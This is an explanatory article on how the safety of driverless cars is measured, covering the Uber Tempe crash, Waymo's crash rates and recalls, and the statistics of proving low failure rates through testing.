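Crashes are much easier to count than the harms of a social media feed. A crash has a date and a place, police and insurers record it, and everybody agrees that it should not have happened. The failures of driverless cars are therefore better documented than those of most other uses of machine learning, though the most useful data concern a single company, Waymo. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed roadworks, sometimes after the company had changed the software to prevent this.

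### The driving loop

Driving software runs through the same five steps many times a second. The table follows one invented pedestrian through them.

| Step | What happens | Example of an error | Effect on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Cameras, radar and lidar measure the surroundings | Low sun blinds a camera | The detector gets a picture in which she is hard to see |
| Detect | Models find objects and classify them | A model labels her as a vehicle | The prediction model expects her to move as a vehicle would |
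| Predict | Models estimate where each object will go | Her predicted path stays in the next lane | The planner treats the lane ahead as free |
| Plan | Software chooses a path and a speed | The plan keeps the present speed | The brakes get no command |
| Act | Computers steer, brake and accelerate | The brakes respond late | The next round starts with the car closer to her |

An error can grow as it passes from one stage of the software to the next. Suppose the detector places a pedestrian 20 centimetres too far left in one picture and 20 centimetres too far right in the next, a tenth of a second later. Each position is only slightly wrong, but together they imply a sideways speed of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 metres per second, which is running speed. Averaging over more pictures gives a steadier estimate, but the software then takes longer to detect that someone has started to run.

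The repetition also corrects many errors, such as missing a pedestrian in one picture, so the dangerous errors are those that last for many rounds.

Better detection cannot prevent every failure, because the planner can choose badly even when it has the right information. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in April 2026. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles. While working on a permanent fix, the company kept its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

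### Supervised and driverless cars

Engineers sort automated cars into levels by what the human has to do. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), from the American car insurers' research institute, gives the main distinctions. At Level 2, which includes General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, the car steers and brakes but a driver must always watch the road. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching in certain conditions but must take over on request. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's cars, the car drives without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere, does not exist yet.

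The crash rate of a supervised car measures the software and the driver together. Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of these errors. The car then fails once every million miles. Without the driver, it would fail 100 times as often, so a good record under supervision does not show that a car is ready to drive alone.

The driver may also catch fewer errors over time. IIHS warns that supervising is monotonous, which makes people less attentive, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. If the driver goes from catching 99% of errors to catching 90%, failures become ten times as common even though the software is no worse.

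### The Tempe crash of 2018

Both problems contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents.

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at 45 mph. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. A car braking hard from that speed on a dry road stops in about 30 metres.

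According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software kept changing its label for the woman crossing the road, but never labelled her a "pedestrian" because it used that label only for people near a crosswalk. When it labelled her a "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. When it labelled her an "unknown object", it predicted that she would stay where she was. Each time the label changed, the software also treated her as a new object with no past positions, so it could not work out from her movement that she was crossing.

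The planner therefore did not brake. The software did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid it. Braking could still have made the impact less severe, but Uber had designed the system not to brake hard for that purpose alone and to leave the emergency to the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

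Uber had removed two other safeguards by switching off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking and by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the state's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there.

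The car was an experimental one, and its faults say little about how often a current driverless car crashes.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. It compares its crashes over those miles with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

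| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes. Allowing for chance, a count of three is consistent with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement.

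Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and how far its cars improve on human drivers depends greatly on the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's total. Careful driving can keep a car from running into other vehicles more reliably than it can prevent them from running into it.

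The overall figure also depends heavily on San Francisco. The city accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the crashes expected from human drivers, because its human crash rate is so high. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, 71% fewer in Phoenix and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be about 73%.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

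The benchmark starts from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They must then account for several differences between the two datasets.

Comparisons of crash rates between Waymo cars and human drivers depend on the unit used. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in a crash after 100 miles. A Waymo car that hits a human-driven car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers. Comparing its one crash in 100 miles with the human figure of one in 200 would make it look twice as dangerous. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Each police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles on average.

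People do not report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo's researchers divide the recorded rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, because it has no good estimate of how many go unreported.

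A fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers has to account for where in a city the cars drive. For example, if human drivers crashed six times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs, and did 20% of their driving downtown, their average would be 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 crashes per million miles. Robotaxis that did 70% of their driving downtown should instead be compared with a human rate of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. Waymo's researchers reweight the human rate in this way for small areas of each city. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but the researchers cannot adjust for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

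In 2025 the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers that applied these methods to the first 56.7 million driverless miles. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and compared the rates separately for each type of crash. This is useful because a big drop in a common type could otherwise hide an increase in a rarer one. According to Waymo, the newer figures use the same methods. Although reviewers can check whether the methods are sound, the study is still not independent, because Waymo was studying its own cars.

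### What the insurers' institute found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own count, using the crash reports that companies testing or running automated cars sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or there was no real crash. That left 736 crashes. Many were trivial, since under the rules of the time even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash.

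The researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They always counted a crash with a deployed airbag, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes were reportable by this test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Over about 50 million driverless miles, that is 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same places. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

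The two sets of results agree less well city by city.

| City | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The IIHS figure for Austin comes from a small sample and means little. The gap between San Francisco's two figures is harder to dismiss, because the city has the largest reduction in one column and a much smaller one in the other. The columns cover different years and different kinds of crash, and minor collisions may be common on crowded streets even for a car that seldom injures anyone. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the more dangerous parts of the city where its cars do most of their driving. Whatever the reason, the claim about injuries has stronger support than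 any claim about crashes in general.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo supplies much of the data itself. The law requires it to report crashes, and anyone can check its published list of them against the federal database. But companies do not have to report their mileage, and IIHS too relied on the miles that Waymo volunteers. An error in that mileage would change the conclusion only if it were very large. Waymo's injury crash rate would not match the human rate unless it had driven less than a fifth of the miles it claims.

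Critics also point out that Waymo's cars drive only in areas that the company has chosen and mapped. The human benchmark comes from the same areas, which makes the comparison fair, but the result applies only there. None of the cities gets much snow, for example. The cars have also driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so the crash figures don't show how safe the cars are on freeways.

The precision of a comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers depends mostly on the number of events in the smaller sample, as Waymo points out. That sample is Waymo's, because Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, more than 10,000 times as far as Waymo's cars have driven in total. With 183 injury crashes, the true reduction in such crashes could be anywhere between about 79% and 85%, allowing for chance, and more data on human drivers would hardly narrow the range. Deaths are much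 rarer, and Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to make a claim about them.

A robotaxi is empty on its way to a customer, so fewer people can be injured if it crashes, which could explain part of the fall in injury crashes. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it may not be enough. Waymo cites a study, done with the insurer Swiss Re, of insurance claims across 25 million miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of all ages and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

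The figures also combine every version of the software since driverless service began. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group for a reliable comparison. A new release can therefore introduce a dangerous fault without visibly changing the crash rate, as happened in the autumn of 2025.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross the road. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency had only one report, but it concluded that other cases were likely because Waymo's fleet was driving about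 two million miles a week.

By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by self-driving cars since the start of the school year. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools reported six violations.

Waymo's engineers had meanwhile found a cause, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes. The software has a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem until a release of 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the planner moved the car on to clear the path. Tests of the prediction model alone could easily have missed this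 problem, because the change in prediction exposed a weakness in planning.

Waymo sent a correction to its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, the Austin school district asked the company to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses, until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, wrote to ask Waymo whether it would stop and whether it planned a recall. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, according to the district, Waymo refused to stop and had received its 20th citation by 1 December, after the correction.

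On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. No vehicle had to go to a garage, because Waymo owns the fleet and had already updated it. Waymo reported that all the vehicles had the defect, which is expected because they run the same software. It linked 12 citations to the defect and mentioned no collisions. Austin alone had counted 20 citations, so at least eight had another cause or Waymo had not traced them to this defect.

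Even after the correction, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was picking up children. The software then sent a remote assistant, a Waymo worker in Michigan who can advise cars in unclear situations, a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had been right to stop, and the human safeguard led it to break the law. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus.

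In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall's remedy had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished correcting the software, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

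Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. Waymo's reply is also evidence of progress. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, and at that rate the school weeks between March and November would have brought roughly 40 more. But a car is cited only if a camera or an officer catches it and somebody follows up, so citations can stop even if violations continue. NHTSA now has to find out what caused the incidents after the correction.

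### Closed freeway lanes

A second fault, with a similar history, led Waymo cars to drive into freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into these zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such entries to the software sometimes failing to recognise the construction zone and the planner sometimes giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

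Waymo took its cars off freeways and in June recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The updated software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car if it might be inside one. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's cars from California freeways. A DMV spokesman called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo stressed that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended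 freeway rides in every city that had them. The ban lasts until the company shows it has corrected the problem.

In these accounts, 15 of the 16 cars that entered construction zones did so on three days. A common-cause failure would tend to produce this pattern, since a layout of cones that causes an error in one Waymo car can cause the same error in every other one that passes. Other shared conditions can have a similar effect. Waymo cars in San Francisco shut down during a power cut, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

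### A child struck in Santa Monica

The cars in the school bus cases broke the law without hitting anyone. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, and it is not clear that the car broke any rule. She had got out of a car in a queue near her school and hurried across the road between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo was going 17 mph where the limit was 25, just past a 15 mph stretch. It braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which is also a preliminary account.

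NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. Once its brakes engage, a car braking hard stops within about 4 metres from 17 mph and within about 2 metres from 12 mph. A careful human driver who saw children and a row of stopped cars might have slowed down before any child appeared in the road. Even if the detector worked perfectly, the car could have been going too fast, because the danger came from someone the sensors could not yet detect.

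### A low crash rate and a repeated fault

The school bus fault hardly affected Waymo's crash rate. In the seven weeks covered by the 12 citations, the fleet drove about 14 million miles. At its usual rate, it would have had nine or ten injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 53 for human drivers. The illegal passes added none. If one of them had injured a child, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers for those weeks would have dropped from 82% to about 80%, a change well within the range of chance.

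The fault also looks rare when measured per mile, at one citation in about 1.2 million miles. But a car can pass a stopped school bus only when it meets one. If the cars met one every 5,000 miles, they would have met 2,800 and illegally passed about one in 230. A parent at the bus stop would care about that rate, and crashes per million miles do not measure it.

A regulator needs both crash rates and reports of individual incidents, for different decisions. The crash rate helps in deciding whether the cars should be on the road at all. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, replacing its rides with human-driven ones would lead to more injuries. But the crash rate is of little use for deciding whether the cars handle school buses or construction zones properly, since those situations make up a tiny part of all driving. To judge that, a regulator has to look at individual incidents, ask what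 caused them and check whether they continue after the correction.

When reporters asked about the school buses, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record. That record is a good argument against banning the cars, but the Austin school district had asked only for a pause during certain hours of the school day. Evidence that human drivers pass stopped buses more often would have been a better defence. They may well do so, given the five who did in January, and Waymo's safety board did review data on human drivers before deciding on the recall. But even if Waymo's cars pass buses less often, it is reasonable to demand more of a company that can correct the fault in its whole fleet within two weeks.

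Regulators often have only incidents by which to judge companies other than Waymo. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driverless Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo, because the others did not publish their driverless miles. Crash counts can be misleading without mileage. The Los Angeles Times found that the number of crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the rate per million miles fell.

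California's freeway ban is narrow enough to fit both kinds of evidence. It keeps the cars off freeways, where the fault occurs, and allows them on city streets, where they compare favourably with human drivers. Waymo cannot use its crash figures to argue against the ban, because those figures exclude freeways.

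## How much testing it takes to show a low failure rate

Waymo has not driven enough miles to support a claim about deaths. A short calculation gives the number of miles required, and the same calculation applies to face comparisons and aircraft computers.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without a failure. Its failure rate p may still be above zero, since a system that fails once in a million trials will usually pass a thousand of them. But the chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The tester looks for the value of p at which this chance is down to 5%:

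(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3 / n the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The 95% means that if a system's true failure rate is at or above the bound, the test will reveal at least one failure at least 95% of the time. About one in 20 systems exactly at the bound will still pass by luck.

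Turned round, the rule says that showing a rate of at most p takes 3 / p trials without a failure.

| Claim | Exposure needed without a failure | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| At most one false match in a million comparisons | 3 million comparisons | 6 million people, each in one comparison |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph for 12.5 years |
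| At most one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | One unit running for about 340,000 years |

The face test is harder than it looks. A tester can make 3 million comparisons from only 2,450 photographs of different people by comparing each with all the others. But every face then takes part in 2,449 comparisons, and one face that resembles many others can cause a cluster of false matches. For the comparisons to be fully independent, no person can appear in more than one pair.

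The driving figures come from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND. The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is the 2013 rate for American roads. The mileage needed depends on the confidence the tester wants. At 99% confidence, the 3.0 becomes 4.6 and the test takes about 420 million miles. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles are enough.

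### When failures occur

A death during the test does not settle the question against the cars, but it makes the test longer. If a given failure rate would produce m failures on average over the whole test, the chance of seeing k or fewer is

e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + mᵏ/k!).

This chance is 5% when m is 3.0 for no failures (k = 0), 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two. The table applies these values to the human death rate.

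| Deaths during the test | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed | Observed rate as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million | 0% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million | 21% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million | 32% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million | 39% |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.56 billion | 59% |

The same numbers apply to the British Transport Police's face recognition trial, which had one false alert in 330,000 faces. The upper bound on its false alert rate is 4.7 / 330,000, or about one in 70,000.

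The tester has to choose the length of the test in advance. Suppose a company plans to drive 275 million miles, has one death, and extends the test to 435 million miles. The extension gives a fleet no safer than human drivers a second chance to pass, raising its probability of passing by luck from 5% to 7.6%.

Even a fleet with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

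### Why a small improvement is so hard to show

As the last column of the table indicates, a test with few deaths can only confirm a large improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculated what it would take to show that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths really is better than human drivers. With h for the human rate and r for the fleet's, they use the approximation

miles = r × (z / (h − r))².

For the fleet to have an even chance of passing at 95% confidence, z must be 1.645, which requires about 5 billion miles of driving. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. Chance typically moves a count of 43 up or down by its square root, about 6.6, and the gap of 11 is just large enough to be distinguished from chance at that confidence level. For an 80% chance of passing, z must be 2.487, and the distance rises to 11 billion miles.

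The formula for the required miles has the square of the gap between the fleet's and human drivers' death rates in its denominator, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is no worse than human drivers takes only 275 million miles because that calculation assumes nobody dies. A fleet 20% better than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of driving that far without a death.

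Testing for more common harms takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20% improvement in reported injuries would take 161 million miles.

These calculations are optimistic because they treat the death rate for human drivers as fixed and known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles got better, so a fleet that passes a comparison with human drivers today might not pass it in ten years.

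### What the driverless miles show about deaths

When *Driving to Safety* appeared, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo's cars have now driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, almost exactly the distance in the rule-of-three calculation. But the calculation also requires that nobody died over that distance, and Waymo's summary figures do not show whether anyone did.

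Waymo's category "serious injury or worse" includes deaths and contains three crashes. Waymo requests the police report for each crash it has reported to the regulator as serious or fatal, and counts the crash if the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. If the report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash as "unknown". It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, and those in which its car was parked in a proper space, because human crash statistics leave out such vehicles too.

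Waymo says it will later publish fatal crashes as a separate category. Combining them with serious injuries makes sense because a count of serious injuries alone would make a car look safer than it is if its crashes tended to kill people outright.

If none of the three crashes was fatal, the upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes would be 1.1 per 100 million miles. With one fatal crash it would be 1.7, and with three it would be 2.9. The evidence can't rule out rates up to these bounds, but the true rate may be far lower. The bounds are only roughly comparable with the rate of 1.09, which counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes and covers all kinds of American roads.

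If the cars are much safer than human drivers, more miles could soon show it. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have an 87% chance of at most two deaths in 578 million miles, which would be few enough to show that it is safer. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027. If its cars were only 20% safer, it would need 11 billion miles, which would take more than 50 years at that rate.

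Kalra and Paddock said it was impossible to drive the necessary miles before selling the cars to the public, and so far they have been right. Waymo got most of its miles by carrying passengers.

### The case against testing alone

Aircraft software has to meet a much lower failure rate than a car does. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish rates below one failure in 10 million hours. Their example was a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, it would take an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure when testing a single unit, and 114 years when testing 10,000 units together.

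Butler and Finelli then considered two ways round this. One is to fix each bug as testing reveals it, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In the experiment they used, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each bug takes longer to find than the one before because it causes failures less often.

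The other way is to test faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a day, if a computer can check each input in a tenth of a second. The expected test time is then 1.3 years. But flight control software handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at that speed would be no faster than real time.

Cheap computing has weakened this second argument. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten units, but a company today might run a million simulated copies and accumulate 10 billion hours in just over a year. The main difficulty then is whether the simulated inputs are like the real ones.

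Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that society often asks for more reliability from critical software than anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood later described the levels that engineers can scientifically justify claiming as "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

Neither argument rules out software that reliable. A program may contain no dangerous bugs and so never fail dangerously, but no feasible test can distinguish it from one that fails once in a hundred million hours.

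Later researchers have mostly accepted the arithmetic and questioned what follows from it. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing cannot give a low enough bound on the failure rate of aircraft software, but asks whether the rate needs to be that low. It may not, because if a pilot or a backup system prevents 99 of every 100 software failures from becoming accidents, the software can fail 100 times as often as the aircraft may crash. And if engineers ground the fleet and correct each fault after its first failure, the number of failures can't exceed the number of faults, however long the aircraft fly.

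Others want to add evidence from outside the test, such as design reviews and mathematical proofs, though this evidence can also be wrong. Strigini (2025) points out in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the costly analyses behind very low accident probabilities often prove wrong, even when nobody acted in bad faith. Suppose an analysis promises one failure in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a mistake and the true rate is one in a million hours. That possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.000001 failures per hour to the expected rate, or one failure in 100 million hours, which is ten times the promised rate.

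### What breaks the simple formula

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, conditions stay the same, and the system does not change. Tests of learned models usually violate all three assumptions.

A camera model that processes 3 million frames without an error, at ten frames a second, has been tested on only 83 hours of video. If its errors come in runs of about ten seconds, the test contains roughly 30,000 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then one run of errors in 10,000 ten-second stretches, which is much weaker than one error in a million frames.

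An upper bound on the failure rate also holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, 1% of them in snow. The bound for all its driving equals the human death rate, but the bound for snow rests on only 2.75 million miles and is 100 times as high. If the company moves to a city where 20% of the miles are snowy, the old record can't rule out an overall death rate 20 times the human one. The cars may be safe in snow, but the test provides almost no evidence of whether they are.

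Software updates are the hardest problem for a company that keeps improving its product. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only if it was done on the version of the software that the claim covers. Applied strictly, this rule resets the mileage count to zero with each release. Waymo would have to run one version for about 16 months to drive 275 million miles, without correcting faults like the one with school buses.

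Ignoring updates is no better, because the August 2025 release made the cars worse at stopping for school buses. Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence if engineers can argue that the update left most of the cars' behaviour unchanged, but there is no agreed method for calculating how much.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) tried to account directly for changes in the software. They fitted models of the kind that Butler and Finelli had criticised to 51 months of Waymo's test data, studying how often a human driver took over, which is far more common than a death. They concluded that such models could help a company plan its tests, a modest use, provided it keeps checking and recalibrating the predictions.

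### Ways to need less testing

Each way to reduce test driving replaces some of it with an assumption, and the result is unreliable if that assumption is wrong.

Testing in simulation relies on the simulated world resembling the real one. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Road tests couldn't provide this evidence as cheaply or safely. But because the sample includes only crashes that people had, it can't reveal crashes that only the software would cause, for example by driving into a closed construction zone.

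In a scenario test, engineers list situations that a car must handle and check each one, either in simulation or on a closed track. This assumes that a car that passes will also cope with situations not on the list. Human driving tests rely on the same assumption. Kalra (2017) told a committee of Congress, in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, that passing a driving test does not prove that someone will drive safely, but that the authorities accept it as enough for a licence. An examiner can count on a person's lifetime of seeing and understanding things that the test does not cover, but it is much less certain that a learned model can interpret things outside its test.

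Testers can also sample rare cases deliberately. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle once in 10,000 miles of city driving, and a car gets through 30,000 staged versions without hitting anyone. By the rule of three, it hits at most one in 10,000 such pedestrians. Multiplying the two rates gives

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000,

or at most one such collision in 100 million miles. Ordinary driving would have taken 300 million miles to show the same. But if pedestrians really step out every 2,000 miles, the bound is five times as high. The staged cases must also be as difficult as the real ones, and the result covers only this kind of collision.

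Bayesian methods start from what engineers believed before the test. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody has. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a conservative version that needs much less, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Many sets of probabilities fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Earlier versions handled only tests without failures, since they were meant for systems such as nuclear reactor protection. The newer version also handles tests with failures, because cars on public roads sometimes crash.

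As an example, suppose engineers are 90% confident before any driving that a fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate h. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly h / 10 and a 10% chance that it is just above h. The odds in favour of the lower rate start at 9 to 1. After n miles without a death they are

9 × e^(0.9 × h × n).

To be 95% confident, the engineers need odds of 19 to 1, which takes 76 million miles instead of 275 million. If they had started only 70% confident, it would take 214 million miles, and at 50% it would take 300 million, more than with no prior belief at all. The method therefore saves a lot of driving only if the engineers were already fairly sure, and Strigini's warning about mistaken analyses applies to that prior confidence.

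### Running a new model silently

A company with cars on the road can test a new model in shadow mode. The old model drives while the new one receives the same sensor data and computes its outputs without affecting the car. Testing this way puts nobody at risk, and every mile the fleet drives adds evidence about the new model.

This method assumes that the new model would meet the same inputs if it were in control. That is reasonable for a model that detects pedestrians, but less so for the software that plans the car's path. If the new planner would have braked earlier, engineers have no record of how the car behind would have reacted. Somebody also has to determine the right answer, since two models that agree may both be wrong.

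Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to use such evidence for a single component. They divide the operating conditions into situations by weather and light, and keep a separate count for each. If the component succeeded s times in n trials, its estimated success rate in that situation is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The estimate starts at one half and moves towards the observed rate as trials accumulate. To get an overall figure, the method weights each situation by how often it occurs. If it is unclear which situation the car was in, the method splits the evidence between the possible situations.

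The researchers tried this on a detector that looked for people in recorded street pictures. Each person annotators marked counted as one trial.

| Situation | People in the pictures | People found | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

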